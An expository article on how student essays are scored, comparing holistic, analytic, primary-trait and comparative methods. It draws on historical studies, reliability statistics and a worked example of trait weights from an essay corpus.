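# Holistic and trait-based scoring of student essays: what one overall score can and cannot capture

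## Essay scores and why readers disagree

An essay score is a number that stands for the quality of a piece of writing, and it comes in two main forms. A holistic score is a single number that a reader gives directly to the whole essay. Trait scores, also called analytic scores, are separate numbers for named qualities such as argument, organization or grammar. Teachers use essay scores to see who needs help, and colleges use them in admissions and to place new students in writing courses. The US Foreign Service was already scoring candidates' essays in the 1940s. An admissions officer often has to act on the score without reading the essay.

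Unlike a multiple-choice test, an essay has no answer key, so someone has to judge it, and two competent readers often give the same essay different scores. This disagreement has been a problem in essay testing for more than a century, and several scoring methods now in use began as attempts to reduce it.

### How a scoring session works

Large testing programs follow much the same routine, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organization that builds and scores tests, describes in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). It starts with the question, or prompt, that students write about. The test's designers then write a rubric, which describes what earns each score. One sample rubric runs from 5, for "a well-articulated response that conveys meaning clearly", down to 1, for "fundamental deficiencies in writing". Because such phrases are loose, a panel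 of experts picks real essays to illustrate every score and agrees on a score for each essay. A reader who is unsure whether a new essay deserves a 3 or a 4 can then compare it with these examples.

Readers (also called raters, a term that includes scoring programs) train on these sample papers. They then take a qualifying test in which they score essays whose scores the experts have already agreed on. A reader who fails usually gets a second attempt. Checks continue during actual scoring. In one of ETS's worked examples, about one essay in twenty is planted and has a known score, and a supervisor also rescores at least one or two of each reader's essays per session.

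Many programs have two readers score each essay independently, with a rule for what happens when they differ. On the paper version of the writing test from ACT, an American college admission test, each reader gives a score from 1 to 6 on each of four traits. ACT adds the two readers' scores, so a 3 and a 4 make a 7. If the scores are more than one point apart, such as a 2 and a 5, a third reader scores the essay to resolve the difference. Essays written online now go first to a scoring program, which ACT trained on tens of thousands of human-scored essays. A person reviews the essay if the program's confidence is low or the essay is randomly selected for checking.

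### Construct, reliability and validity

Testing specialists use three terms to describe what makes a score meaningful. The construct is the ability or quality that a score is meant to measure, such as skill in written argument. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that would recur with other readers or with the same readers on another day. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score.

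If a college scored its applicants' essays by counting misspelled words, two clerks with the same dictionary would reach nearly the same count for every essay, so the scores would be highly reliable. But the college would have no evidence that the count measures how well an applicant can argue a case, so the scores wouldn't be valid for that purpose. They might still be valid for deciding who gets a spelling workbook, because validity depends on how a score is used.

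If a score depends mostly on which reader scored the essay, it can't support any claim about the writer. In classical measurement theory, reliability is therefore a precondition for validity, though the spelling example shows that reliability alone is far from sufficient.

### Correlation, agreement and kappa

Three statistics are common in comparisons of two readers. Correlation measures how closely their scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. A negative value means that one reader's high scores go with the other's low ones. Percentage agreement is the share of essays to which both gave the same score. Kappa is the agreement they reached beyond chance, as a fraction of the most they could have reached beyond chance.

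Correlation and percentage agreement can differ. If one reader always scores essays exactly one point lower than another, their scores have a correlation of 1 and a percentage agreement of 0.

Wood, Nam and Li (2026), in *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*, give all three figures for human readers on 5,128 ACT essays. On the trait called Ideas and Analysis, the first and second readers gave the same score to 68% of the essays and were within a point of each other on nearly all the rest. Their correlation was .83. Kappa was only .55, because most essays got a 3 or a 4 and matches come cheap when scores bunch up like that. Two readers who dealt out scores blindly in the same proportions would still match on about 29% of the essays. The real readers covered 39 of the 71 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which is .55. (A weighted version of kappa, which punishes large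 gaps more than small ones, is the usual yardstick for scoring programs.)

None of these figures measures how much a writer's own performance varies. Paul Diederich, then an examiner at the University of Chicago, reported a 1943 study in which a quarter of the students got a different score when they wrote a second essay three weeks later. Haswell and Elliot (2019) describe the case in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, an annotated bibliography of early essay scoring. To address the problem, Diederich had students at Chicago write two essays over six hours, with two readers for each.

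### The 1961 study

Early attempts to make readers score essays more consistently assumed that competent readers agree on what makes writing good, which nobody had properly checked. In 1912 Milo Hillegas, a professor at Columbia University, published a scale of 21 sample compositions, ordered from worst to best. A teacher could score a pupil's paper by finding the sample closest to it in quality. *Large-Scale Writing Assessment Practices and the Influence of Objectivity*, a history of the period, includes Hillegas's definition of the merit his scale measured: "just that quality which competent persons commonly consider as merit".

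Huot recounts in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that researchers were already calling essay marks unreliable in 1912. In 1941 the College Board, which ran the main American admission tests, dropped its essay examination under wartime pressure to enroll students quickly. Through the 1950s and 1960s, tests of writing relied heavily on multiple-choice questions about grammar and usage. A 1952 ETS report, *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, described efforts to improve essay tests as having reached "a stone wall".

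Diederich had moved to ETS by then. He studied the disagreement itself with the psychometrician John French and the statistician Sydell Carlton. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), they collected 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability and had 53 readers grade them. The readers came from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They had nine grades to choose from and no instructions about standards, because the researchers wanted to see how educated people grade when left to themselves. A shared rubric would have hidden the differences they were looking for.

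Of the 300 essays, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was .31. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. The researchers had not expected unanimity, but they still called the result disturbing.

The first of those numbers is the one people remember, but it's a little unfair to the readers, because the number of different grades an essay receives depends on how many people grade it. With 53 readers, one eccentric can add another grade to the list, while a panel of four could never give more than four. The correlation isn't inflated in this way, and .31 is still low. If it is roughly the reliability of one reader, the Spearman–Brown formula for pooled judgments, *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* readers who correlate at *r*, implies that a college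 would have to average the grades of about nine such readers to reach a reliability of .80.

More than half of the variability in the grades was random error or the private taste of individual readers. To look for a pattern in the rest, the researchers used factor analysis, which explains a large table of correlations by a few underlying influences. Their table had 1,378 correlations, one for each pair of the 53 readers. Factor analysis is usually applied to tests. If scores on vocabulary, reading and spelling tests rise and fall together, the analyst infers a common factor behind them. Here the readers took the place of the tests. Where some readers agreed with each other more closely than with everybody else, the analysis produced a factor for that cluster, and each reader got a loading, a number showing how closely his or her grades followed that factor. Factor analysis doesn't name the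 factors, so the researchers named them by drawing on the comments the readers had written about the papers.

They found five clusters, which they called "schools of thought":

- **Ideas:** what the writer had to say.
- **Form:** how the writer organized it.
- **Flavor:** the style and personality of the writing.
- **Mechanics:** errors in grammar, punctuation and the like.
- **Wording:** the choice of words.

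The largest group of readers, sixteen of the 53, judged essays mainly by their ideas. A thoughtful paper full of spelling mistakes could therefore seem good to one reader and poor to another, even if both read it carefully.

The study became famous for the differences between schools of readers, but the researchers also found what they called a substantial core of common agreement on the papers' general merit. The table of correlations between the factors, given in an appendix, had what the report calls "rank one", so a single shared standard is enough to account for all of them. Each correlation in such a table is the product of two numbers, one for each factor. To take invented figures, if the ideas school follows the common standard at .6 and the mechanics school follows it at .5, the two schools will correlate at .30.

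Haswell and Elliot see in this the empirical discovery of the holistic score. That seems generous, because the analysis shows that the readers had one dimension in common but doesn't identify it, and with a median correlation of .31 it was weak in any one reader's grades. They are right, though, that "five schools" is a lopsided summary. Factor analysis includes a step called rotation, in which the analyst picks among equally accurate mathematical descriptions of the same table, and the rotation in the 1961 study made the general factor less prominent. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, ran a similar analysis on 20 readers and 38 essays but emphasized the general factor, which was large. They also reported three weak groups of readers, which they thought might be due to chance.

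### Two responses

If readers share some judgment about what makes an essay good, a testing program can try to measure that shared judgment and cancel out their differences. Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman did this at ETS in a study they proposed in 1961 and published in 1966. Each student wrote five essays, and five readers scored each essay rapidly, as a whole, on a three-point scale. The readers were to discuss sample papers first. Pooling the five scores let individual tastes offset one another, and the results proved reliable. British examiners had been pooling scores for decades, but the study helped bring actual writing back into American tests. Later programs relied more on training, with rubrics, sample papers and third readings, to get readers to set their own preferences aside.

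Training does seem to make readers agree more. The .83 between ACT's readers is much higher than the .31 of 1961. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ACT's readers score one trait at a time on a shorter scale, and the essays are different, but a common rubric and practice in using it probably explain a good part of the gap. Higher agreement doesn't show that the common standard is the right one, though. If a rubric has every reader ignore flavor, agreement will rise whether or not flavor is part of good writing.

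In 1966 Diederich offered schoolteachers a scale of eight qualities, each worth up to five points. He expanded the five factors from his 1961 study to eight mainly by splitting mechanics into parts such as punctuation, spelling and handwriting. Critics have since faulted the 1961 study for reducing writing to a few categories. Haswell (2014), who says he was one of them, argues in *Paul B. Diederich?* from Diederich's other papers that he wanted a "common vocabulary" in which teachers could resolve their differences, as opposed to the "blur" of a general impression. If two teachers give a paper a B and a D, the grades alone leave them little to discuss, but separate scores can show that they agree about punctuation and are three points apart on ideas.

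But Diederich's scale also ended in a total. He weighted the eight scores and added them up, so he still had to settle, before anyone had read a paper, the old dispute over how much ideas should count against spelling.

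## Holistic, analytic, primary-trait and comparative scoring

A total like Diederich's looks the same on a student's record as a single score for the whole essay, and people often call both holistic. But Diederich fixed his weights in advance, whereas a reader who scores the whole essay weighs its qualities afresh each time, and the two methods can rank the same essays differently. It helps to distinguish scoring methods by what the reader decides and how that decision becomes a number.

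### Holistic scoring

Haswell and Elliot's strict definition of holistic scoring requires a single mark for the whole essay and at least two independent readings. Most writers drop the second requirement. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what schoolchildren can do, calls its scoring holistic but uses one reader per essay. Applebee (2007), in *Issues in Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, notes that it can do this because it doesn't report scores for individual students.

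In 1950, Ann Coward of ETS published a study of something close to pure holistic scoring. Her readers marked each Foreign Service essay from 1 to 10 for total merit, judging "boldly, decisively, and rapidly". They had to put at least one of the 100 papers in the top category and one in the bottom, and no more than ten in either. A 10 therefore meant that an essay was near the top of those 100, and the same essay might have earned a 7 in a stronger group. Rexford Brown, who scored essays for NAEP in its early years, objected in 1978 that holistic scorers "need never explain what they are doing".

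Many programs now give holistic readers a list of traits to consider. White and Venneman, in *NAEP Scoring of Fourth-Grade Narrative Writing*, describe NAEP's version, "focused holistic scoring". Detailed guides direct the reader's attention to organization, development, syntax and mechanics, but the reader still reads quickly and records a single score for the total impression. Two University of California campuses, UCSB and UCLA, adapted NAEP's guide for stories. A response at their top level, 6, "Tells a well-developed story with relevant descriptive details across the response". It also has good transitions, varied sentences, specific word choices and few errors that matter. Because this level describes an essay that is strong in every trait, a reader scoring a gripping but badly spelled story has to decide which part of the description to overlook.

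In the 1998 NAEP, fourth-graders had 25 minutes to write a story about a child who finds that a castle has appeared overnight. Only 3% of the stories earned the top rating. White and Venneman print one of them, about a boy called John who becomes a knight, fights dragons and dies a legend. The child who wrote it twice writes "know clue" for "no clue". NAEP's readers accept that a child writing with a time limit and no dictionary may make some mistakes, so the story still got the top rating, and its score doesn't show the spelling errors.

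### Analytic scoring

In analytic scoring, the reader scores each trait separately. Carr, in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, writes that a program may or may not combine these scores into a total. One influential scale, which Holly Jacobs and her colleagues published in 1981 for students writing in English as a second language, has five traits: content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. Teachers get all five scores and their sum.

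An analytic rubric describes several levels of performance for each trait. Smarter Balanced's *Narrative Performance Task Writing Rubric* (2022), which a group of US states uses in grades 3 to 8, gives a story the full two points for conventions if it shows "adequate use of correct sentence formation, punctuation, capitalization, grammar usage, and spelling". A pupil whose plot doesn't develop can still earn both points, because the plot counts under other traits.

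Even so, the reader has to form an overall impression of five different skills to give that 2. Smarter Balanced's guidance on this trait is headed "Holistic Scoring". An analytic score is in this sense a set of small holistic judgments, and how much it can show depends on how the designers divided writing into traits. If a rubric combines thesis and argument in one trait called "content", a reader can't use it to record that an essay has a clear thesis but a poor argument.

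NAEP's focused holistic readers may consider the same qualities as an analytic reader, but only the analytic reader records a separate judgment of each. According to Applebee, Diederich himself was suggesting by 1974 that programs use the traits to bring readers to a common standard, then drop them and rely on total scores.

### Traits chosen for the task

Suppose students are asked to write a letter persuading a landlord to fix a broken heater. One student writes an elegant account of a cold winter but never gives the landlord a reason to act. Another writes clumsily but points out that the lease requires heating and that frozen pipes will cost more than the repair. A holistic reader might well prefer the elegant letter.

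In primary-trait scoring, designers work out what a particular piece of writing has to accomplish, and readers score how well each essay accomplishes it. A clumsy letter can therefore outscore a more polished one that serves its purpose less well. Richard Lloyd-Jones developed the method, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) adopted it in the 1970s. In one NAEP guide, for a story about a picture, the trait was how far the writer entered the picture's imaginary world. A primary-trait score is a single number, but it isn't a holistic score, because it leaves out any merit that doesn't serve the task.

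For its report on trends from 1974 to 1984, NAEP had readers give writing both primary-trait and holistic scores. For the primary-trait scores, reported as "task accomplishment", readers used written guides with five levels. For the holistic scores, reported as "overall fluency", they compared papers with one another on a six-point scale, without a rubric. A program that wants to say whether students can persuade a reader needs the primary-trait score, because a paper can rank above the others even if none of them is persuasive.

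The drawback of primary-trait scoring is that every new question needs a new scoring guide. NAEP later moved to one guide for each broad purpose for writing (telling a story, informing or persuading). Applebee says this approach can be seen as either generalized primary-trait scoring or focused holistic scoring.

Liz Hamp-Lyons, a specialist in testing second-language writers, distinguishes a further type, multiple-trait scoring. Readers score several traits separately, as in analytic scoring, but the designers choose the traits for a particular kind of task and group of writers. Carr, following the language tester Lyle Bachman, sorts rating scales by two questions: whether they yield one score or several, and whether they are generic or tailor-made. Crossing these gives four of the methods:

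| | Criteria for writing in general | Criteria chosen for a task |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader records one score** | Holistic | Primary-trait |
| **Reader records several scores** | Analytic | Multiple-trait |

The columns overlap, as NAEP's guides show, and some scales don't fit well in any cell. In *The Use of the Modified Primary Trait Scoring Guide for Placing Students*, Holderer (1992) scored placement essays only for fluency, the ability to readily put ideas into connected prose. He borrowed Lloyd-Jones's idea of isolating one quality but used the same quality for every topic, because the college was always deciding who needed a remedial course.

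### Comparative judgement

A reader can also judge essays without giving any score. In comparative judgement, the reader looks at two essays and says which is better. Many readers do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose factor analysis Diederich's team used in 1961, worked out the principle in 1927. A common modern version is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each essay has a strength, and the chance that essay X beats essay Y is

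*P*(X beats Y) = *s*<sub>X</sub> / (*s*<sub>X</sub> + *s*<sub>Y</sub>).

If readers prefer essay X to essay Y three times out of four, the best estimate is that X is three times as strong as Y. If they also prefer Y to Z three times out of four, X should be nine times as strong as Z, and the model predicts that readers would choose X over Z nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared the two. Readers therefore don't have to compare every pair, which saves a lot of reading, since 1,000 essays make 499,500 pairs. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices at once, and programs usually report their logarithms, which makes X, Y and Z evenly spaced.

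The main attraction of comparative scoring is that a reader's severity doesn't affect the result. A harsh reader who would give two essays a 2 and a 3 picks the same winner as a generous reader who would give them a 4 and a 5. Differences in taste still matter, because a reader who cares about ideas and one who cares about mechanics may choose opposite winners. The model has only one scale, so it treats their disagreement as noise and produces a result somewhere in between.

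Comparative judgment is holistic if judges are told to choose the better essay overall, but a statistical model produces the scores from their choices. The scale has no built-in meaning, so to decide whether an essay passes, a program has to include essays whose standard it already knows in the comparisons or have experts decide where on the scale a pass begins.

### Why a composite is not a holistic score

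A rule calculates a composite score from trait scores, whereas a reader assigns a holistic score directly. This distinction holds even if the rule imitates readers very closely. A reader who has already scored ten traits can still give a holistic score, as long as they are free to ignore the sum of those scores.

Writers on assessment haven't always used these definitions. In an influential 1977 chapter, Charles Cooper called nearly any method holistic if readers weren't tallying features of the text, so his term covered analytic scales too. That usage has faded, but a related one remains in computer science. Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, describe e-rater, an essay-scoring program, as computing a holistic score by taking a weighted sum of trait scores, which is a composite by the definitions here.

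Holistic and analytic scoring can rank essays differently. Stephen Wiseman, a British chief examiner, wrote in 1949 that when he marked school essays analytically, he often found that the obvious best essay was not at the top of the list. He favored general-impression marking, but other evidence points the same way. In 1966 E. Percival compared general-impression marks with a combination of four traits: fluency, effective language, accuracy of composition and accuracy of spelling. The two correlated at .93 for boys and .81 for girls. Squaring those figures shows that the combination could account for 86% of the variation in impression marks for boys and 66% for girls. Some of the remainder must come from inconsistency in the readers, so it overstates how much the four traits missed.

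Composite scores also tend to bunch together. In a British study from around 1934, ten teachers marked 75 essays by impression and another 75 of matched quality on a weighted analytic scale. The impression marks were more spread out. This is probably partly because an essay needs high marks on every trait to get a very high total, and most essays are better at some things than others, so averaging pulls them toward the middle. A reader marking by impression can give an essay a top mark because they love its ideas.

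Carr compared holistic and analytic scales for the composition section of UCLA's English placement test. He concluded that changing the type of scale changes what the section's scores mean and may make the test's total scores no longer comparable. A college that switches from a holistic score to a composite should therefore recheck its cutoff, even if both scores run from 1 to 6.

### Compensation

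Any composite score needs a rule for essays that are stronger in some traits than in others. Under a plain average, an essay that earns 4 for ideas and 1 for grammar ties with one that earns 2.5 for both. An average is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength in one trait offsets weakness in another. Weighting the traits changes how much each can offset the others, but the rule is still compensatory.

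Under a non-compensatory rule, high scores on other traits can't make up for some weaknesses. A program might take the lowest trait score as the total, in which case the uneven essay gets 1 and the even one 2.5. Or it might require at least a 2 on every trait to pass, or bar any essay with a poor argument from the top half of the scale. Such rules make sense when a single deficiency defeats the purpose of the writing, as when a safety notice has good ideas but is too garbled to follow.

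Many scoring systems combine compensatory and non-compensatory rules. Smarter Balanced uses a non-compensatory rule when it gives an off-topic story no score. Compensation can happen even within a single trait. In the Northwest Regional Educational Laboratory's *6+1 Trait® Writing Scoring Continuum*, a paper earns a 4 out of 5 on a trait when "on balance, the strengths outweigh the weaknesses".

Anyone can look up the rule for combining trait scores into a composite. A holistic reader also has to weigh an essay's strong traits against its weak ones, but may let the strengths compensate in one essay and not in the next, and the score doesn't show which happened.

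### The prisons essay

Li and Ng's ICLE++ corpus is useful here because each essay has ten trait scores and a separate overall score. It contains 1,006 persuasive essays on ten topics by university students learning English, drawn from a larger international collection. Most are 500 or 600 words long.

Li and Ng chose the traits with instructors of a first-year writing course, one of whom also trained the readers. The readers were six undergraduates, picked from more than 30 applicants for their accuracy on sample essays. Two of them scored each essay from 1 to 4 in half-point steps, first on the traits and then for overall quality, and settled their differences by discussion. The overall score is holistic, but the readers gave it just after judging the essay on ten separate traits.

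One student essay responds to the claim that the prison system is outdated and that civilized societies should rehabilitate criminals instead of punishing them. The student doubts this claim, concedes that circumstances drive some people to crime, compares prisons to nuclear weapons as a deterrent nobody has managed to replace, and concludes that prisons must stay but that each case needs individual attention. Li and Ng gave the essay 4 for vocabulary, citing words such as "subconscious", and 4 for thesis clarity, but only 2 for persuasiveness because it makes one real argument for prisons and then weakens it by hedging. The overall score was 2.5.

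The weights in the table come from a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum closest to the readers' overall scores across all 1,006 essays.

| Trait | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 4 | .077 | 0.31 |
| Thesis clarity | 4 | .048 | 0.19 |
| Vocabulary | 4 | .075 | 0.30 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | .063 | 0.22 |
| Cohesion | 3.5 | .091 | 0.32 |
| Sentence structure | 3.5 | .097 | 0.34 |
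| Technical quality | 3.5 | .131 | 0.46 |
| Organization | 3 | .120 | 0.36 |
| Development | 2.5 | .190 | 0.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2 | .261 | 0.52 |
| **Sum** | **33.5** | | **3.50** |

In their discussion of this essay, Li and Ng label two scores "cohesion", both 3.5. They justify one of them by citing sensible transitions between ideas, which matches their rubric for coherence, so one label must be a mistake, though it doesn't affect the sums.

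The plain mean is 33.5 / 10 = 3.35. The regression adds a constant of −0.47 to the weighted sum, giving 3.50 − 0.47 = 3.03, or 3 on the half-point scale. An essay with 3.35 on every trait would score 3.40, so this essay's unevenness lowers its score by almost 0.4 points, because its two weakest traits have the largest weights.

Under this compensatory rule, the weights also determine how much a gain on one trait offsets a loss on another. One point of persuasiveness adds as much to the overall score as two points of technical quality. Raising vocabulary from the bottom of the scale to the top adds 0.23, which isn't enough to make up for losing one point of persuasiveness.

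Li and Ng treat a larger weight as a sign that a trait matters more to the overall score, but this interpretation needs some caution. Coherence has the third-highest correlation with overall quality, .625, but the second-smallest weight. Coherent essays in this corpus also tend to be persuasive and well developed, and the regression assigns most of the three traits' shared contribution to the other two. A small weight can therefore mean that a trait adds little once the others are known, even if readers care about it.

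The weighted sum is still half a point above the readers' 2.5. The rubric for overall quality explains much of the gap. Every level above the lowest begins with how well the essay supports its claims. A 3 requires adequate support, which this essay lacks. The description of a 2.5, with support "of little relevance to its claims" and "limited logical development and organization of ideas", is harsh but closer. Two of the essay's three perfect scores were for thesis clarity and staying on topic, which could hardly raise its overall score. The rubric doesn't mention thesis clarity, and it mentions staying on topic only at the lowest level, where an off-topic essay gets a 1.

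The match is still poor, because the description of a 2.5 also includes language problems that make the essay unclear, and this writer earned 3.5 for technical quality. No level describes an essay with good English and a weak argument, so the readers had to choose, and they based the score on the argument. Li and Ng acknowledge that an essay at 2.5 should do fairly badly on most traits, and that the overall score can't reflect this essay's strengths.

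The readers seem to have treated weak support as a ceiling on the overall score, which would be a non-compensatory rule. A weighted sum can't reproduce a ceiling, because each extra point for vocabulary raises the sum by the same amount however bad the argument is. But one essay is little evidence. Before discussion, the two readers' overall scores differed by exactly half a point on 36% of the essays in the corpus, so a gap of that size could be ordinary disagreement. A better test would be whether the overall scores of all the essays with good language and weak arguments fall consistently below their weighted sums.

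## What a single overall score captures

The two readers of the prisons essay judged it in ten other ways before settling on 2.5, and someone who sees only the 2.5 learns none of those judgments. Edward White, who in 1973 directed an English examination for 4,071 students in the California State University system, thought the loss was worth accepting. In a 1984 defense of holistic scoring, which Carr summarizes, he conceded that a single score shows little about a student's strengths and weaknesses. But he argued that analytic scoring is reductionist, that one overall rating tends to be more reliable than several part ratings, and that holistic scoring "has made the direct testing of writing practical". A college that uses the scores for admission or placement must also assume that they are related to how its students write elsewhere. The evidence for these four claims varies a lot in quality.

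### Judging the whole essay

White thought analytic scoring was reductionist, partly because he saw no serious agreement on which sub-skills of writing, if any, can be separated. Hamp-Lyons replied that holistic scoring is more reductive because it turns a complex piece of writing into one number. She is plainly right about the recorded score. White's point can still hold for the reading itself, but only if holistic readers take in the whole essay.

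A single overall score can reflect a writer's command of English more than the essay's content and organization. *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment* (Han and Huang, 2017) describes a 1995 study by Russikoff in which raters scored essays by second-language writers holistically and later scored the same essays analytically. The raters had focused on the writers' English when scoring holistically, and when they scored analytically they were "surprised to see how strong the content and organization" were.

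Sarah Freedman ran a more direct test for her 1977 dissertation at Stanford, which Haswell and Elliot describe. She had sophomores rewrite 32 student papers so that each was strong or weak in content, organization, sentence structure and mechanics. Writing teachers then scored the papers holistically on a four-point scale. Papers with strong content scored 1.06 points higher on average than papers with weak content. Mechanics had an effect of about half a point, and sentence structure about a quarter of a point. Because Freedman varied these qualities, her results show which ones affected the scores, which a correlation can't do. The sizes of the effects are less informative, since they depend on how bad the sophomores made each weak version.

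In a 1984 study of intermediate learners of English, by contrast, Homburg could account for 84% of the variation in holistic scores with five measures of language, including error rates and words per sentence. Freedman's teachers and Homburg's raters may still have agreed about what makes writing good, because a score can only reflect differences that exist among the essays. Stanford students made so few mechanical errors that Freedman and a colleague, Ellen Nold, left mechanics out of another study. When nearly everyone can spell, scores will differ because of ideas, but among learners who still struggle with sentences, much of the difference will come from language. A holistic 3 can therefore reflect mainly argument in one program and mainly grammar in another, even if the rubrics are alike.

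### How closely readers agree

White also claimed that one overall rating tends to be more reliable than several part ratings. Test theory suggests the opposite, because each part rating works like another question on a test, and longer tests are generally more reliable. Either view can be supported, depending on whether the overall score is compared with one part score or with the total of the part scores.

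In Li and Ng's corpus of persuasive essays, the two readers agreed more on overall quality than on any trait. Li and Ng measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large gaps more than small ones. Alpha was .755 for the overall score and ranged from .602 (coherence) to .668 (cohesion) for the traits. Some of the disagreement about traits was about definitions. The readers hadn't settled whether a thesis that is clear but never stated deserves a high score for thesis clarity, and their scores for that trait differed by more than half a point on 21% of the essays, compared with 5% for the overall score. Readers can give an overall score without settling such questions, but these readers scored the traits first, so their agreement is not evidence about quick impressions.

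Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of Writing Ability in Secondary Education*, used separate groups of seven raters for the two methods. The 1,365 German eighth-graders in the study wrote short persuasive and informative texts, most of them under 100 words. One group scored the texts on a five-level overall scale adapted from NAEP's. The other marked 14 criteria, such as grammar and text structure, as reached or not reached. For the overall scale, the share of variation in scores that came from the texts and not from the raters was typically .69. For a single criterion, the comparable figure was .46, and raters agreed so poorly on vocabulary that the researchers dropped it from their later analyses. The sum of all 14 criteria reached .73, because raters' errors on separate criteria partly cancel out when added together.

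Han and Huang also compared an overall score with a total of trait scores. Ten raters at a Turkish university scored 36 student essays on a ten-point holistic scale and, three weeks later, scored them again on five weighted traits that added up to ten points. Reliability for a single rater was .43 for the holistic scores and .41 for the trait totals.

| Writers | One overall score | One trait or criterion | Total of the parts |
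|---|---|---|---|
| University students learning English (ICLE++) | .755 | .602 to .668 | |
| German eighth-graders | .69 | .46 | .73 |
| Turkish undergraduates | .43 | | .41 |

The rows use different statistics, so only comparisons within a row are safe. These comparisons suggest that an overall score does better than a single trait score and about as well as a total.

Holistic and analytic scoring tied in the Turkish study, but the raters disagreed in different ways. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, which accounted for 18% of the variation in the holistic scores but only 10% in the analytic totals. Raters disagreed less about particular essays when scoring holistically, which offset this difference. If a college only wants to rank essays and every rater reads all of them, harshness doesn't matter. By Han and Huang's figures, one rater's reliability is then about .52 for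 holistic scoring and .45 for analytic.

Pooling scores from several raters affects reliability more than the choice between holistic and analytic scoring does. In the Turkish study, adding a second rater raised the reliability of holistic scores from .43 to .60, and ten raters raised it to .88. The reliability of the analytic totals followed nearly the same pattern, reaching .87 with ten raters.

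Han and Huang credit training for the equal results, but all ten raters were trained, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Each training session lasted about 25 minutes. The German raters trained for about 80 hours, which probably explains some of the gap between their .69 and the Turkish raters' .43, though the German scale was also shorter and the students came from every common type of secondary school. In a British experiment that James Britton and his colleagues published in 1966, three markers with only brief written instructions reached a pooled reliability of .77. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies about .53 for one marker, which is higher than the trained Turkish raters reached.

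The German raters were not interchangeable, even after 80 hours. The reliability of the overall and related scales was typically .84 when the same rater scored a text twice, at the beginning and end of the scoring period, and .69 when two different raters scored it. Most of that gap must come from consistent differences between raters in taste or severity.

*Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System* (Bang, 2013) reports agreement of 89% to 93% on more than 9,000 papers, each scored by two American teachers for overall quality and six traits. Scores counted as agreeing if they were no more than one point apart. On a six-point scale, two people scoring at random would agree by that standard 44% of the time, and more often if their scores bunched in the middle.

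Hamp-Lyons made the opposite mistake when she argued that a reliability of .70 means readers agree only 49% of the time. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, not the share of essays given the same score. The German raters had a reliability of .69, but they gave the same overall score to 57% of the texts and were within one level of each other on 97%.

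The result most favorable to analytic scoring comes from a study that used "analytic" to mean grading texts one at a time, not scoring traits. In *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan (2018) randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two ways of grading four 12-year-olds who were learning English, each of whom had written four texts. The "analytic" group graded the texts one assignment at a time over a semester and then gave each child a final grade. The "holistic" group saw all the texts at once and gave only a final grade. Pairs of teachers agreed on the final grade 66% of the time in the analytic group and 46% in the holistic group, with kappas of .60 and .41.

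A grade for one text is itself an overall score, so the study compares two ways of combining holistic judgments. With only four children, the gap in agreement amounts to less than one extra matching grade per pair of teachers. If grades one step apart count as agreement, the gap shrinks to 94% versus 90%. Teachers in both groups gave similar written reasons and ranked the children in nearly the same order, but they had trouble deciding where each child belonged on the A-to-F scale.

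Lestari and Brunfaut cite research that found analytic scales more reliable than holistic ones for writing based on source texts. They suggest that a separate criterion for source use helps raters judge it consistently. With a holistic scale, each rater has to decide how much a clumsy paraphrase should count.

Comparative judgment removes differences in readers' harshness, which were 18% of the variation in the Turkish holistic scores, but each choice between two essays gives little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, an essay compared *n* times with evenly matched essays has an error variance of about 4/*n* on the natural-log scale. If the essays' true strengths have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, readers prefer an essay one standard deviation better than another 73% of the time. Reliability is then 1/(1 + 4/*n*), which is .75 after 12 comparisons per essay and .90 after 36.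 In the Turkish study, four holistic ratings were enough for .75 and twelve for .90. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, and essays that differ more in quality would need fewer comparisons. Still, comparative judgment gets its high reliabilities largely by having readers look at each essay many times.

### What the readers agree about

In an influential 1984 article, Davida Charney questioned whether agreement between holistic readers is worth having. According to *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, she held that holistic reading has to be quick and superficial to be reliable. She thought that factors such as training, monitoring, speed and even peer pressure help readers agree, and she expected thoughtful reading to undermine agreement. If she is right, a program that raises its reliability may be teaching its readers to react to surface features.

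A holistic score partly reflects an essay's length. Nold and Freedman analyzed two timed essays by each of 22 Stanford students and found that the number of words explained 20% of the variation in holistic scores, more than any other feature they measured. But students with more to say usually write more in a fixed time, so even readers who care only about ideas would tend to favor longer essays.

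Freedman's experiment with the rewritten papers counts against Charney, because content affected the scores about twice as much as mechanics did. The German results do too. After adjustment for disagreement between raters, overall scores correlated with content scores at .94 to .98 on four of the tasks, but with scores for correct language at only .65 to .76. Raters who skimmed for mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern. The Swedish teachers who spread their grading over a semester also agreed more than those who did it in one sitting, which fits poorly with the idea that thoughtful reading destroys agreement. But they could rely on their earlier grades, and the study didn't measure how carefully anyone read.

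Huot argued that researchers had concentrated on the reliability of holistic scoring, sometimes equating it with validity, and had assumed without much evidence that the scores were valid. Agreement that comes from training is especially open to this criticism, because readers can learn to share a standard that leaves out part of good writing.

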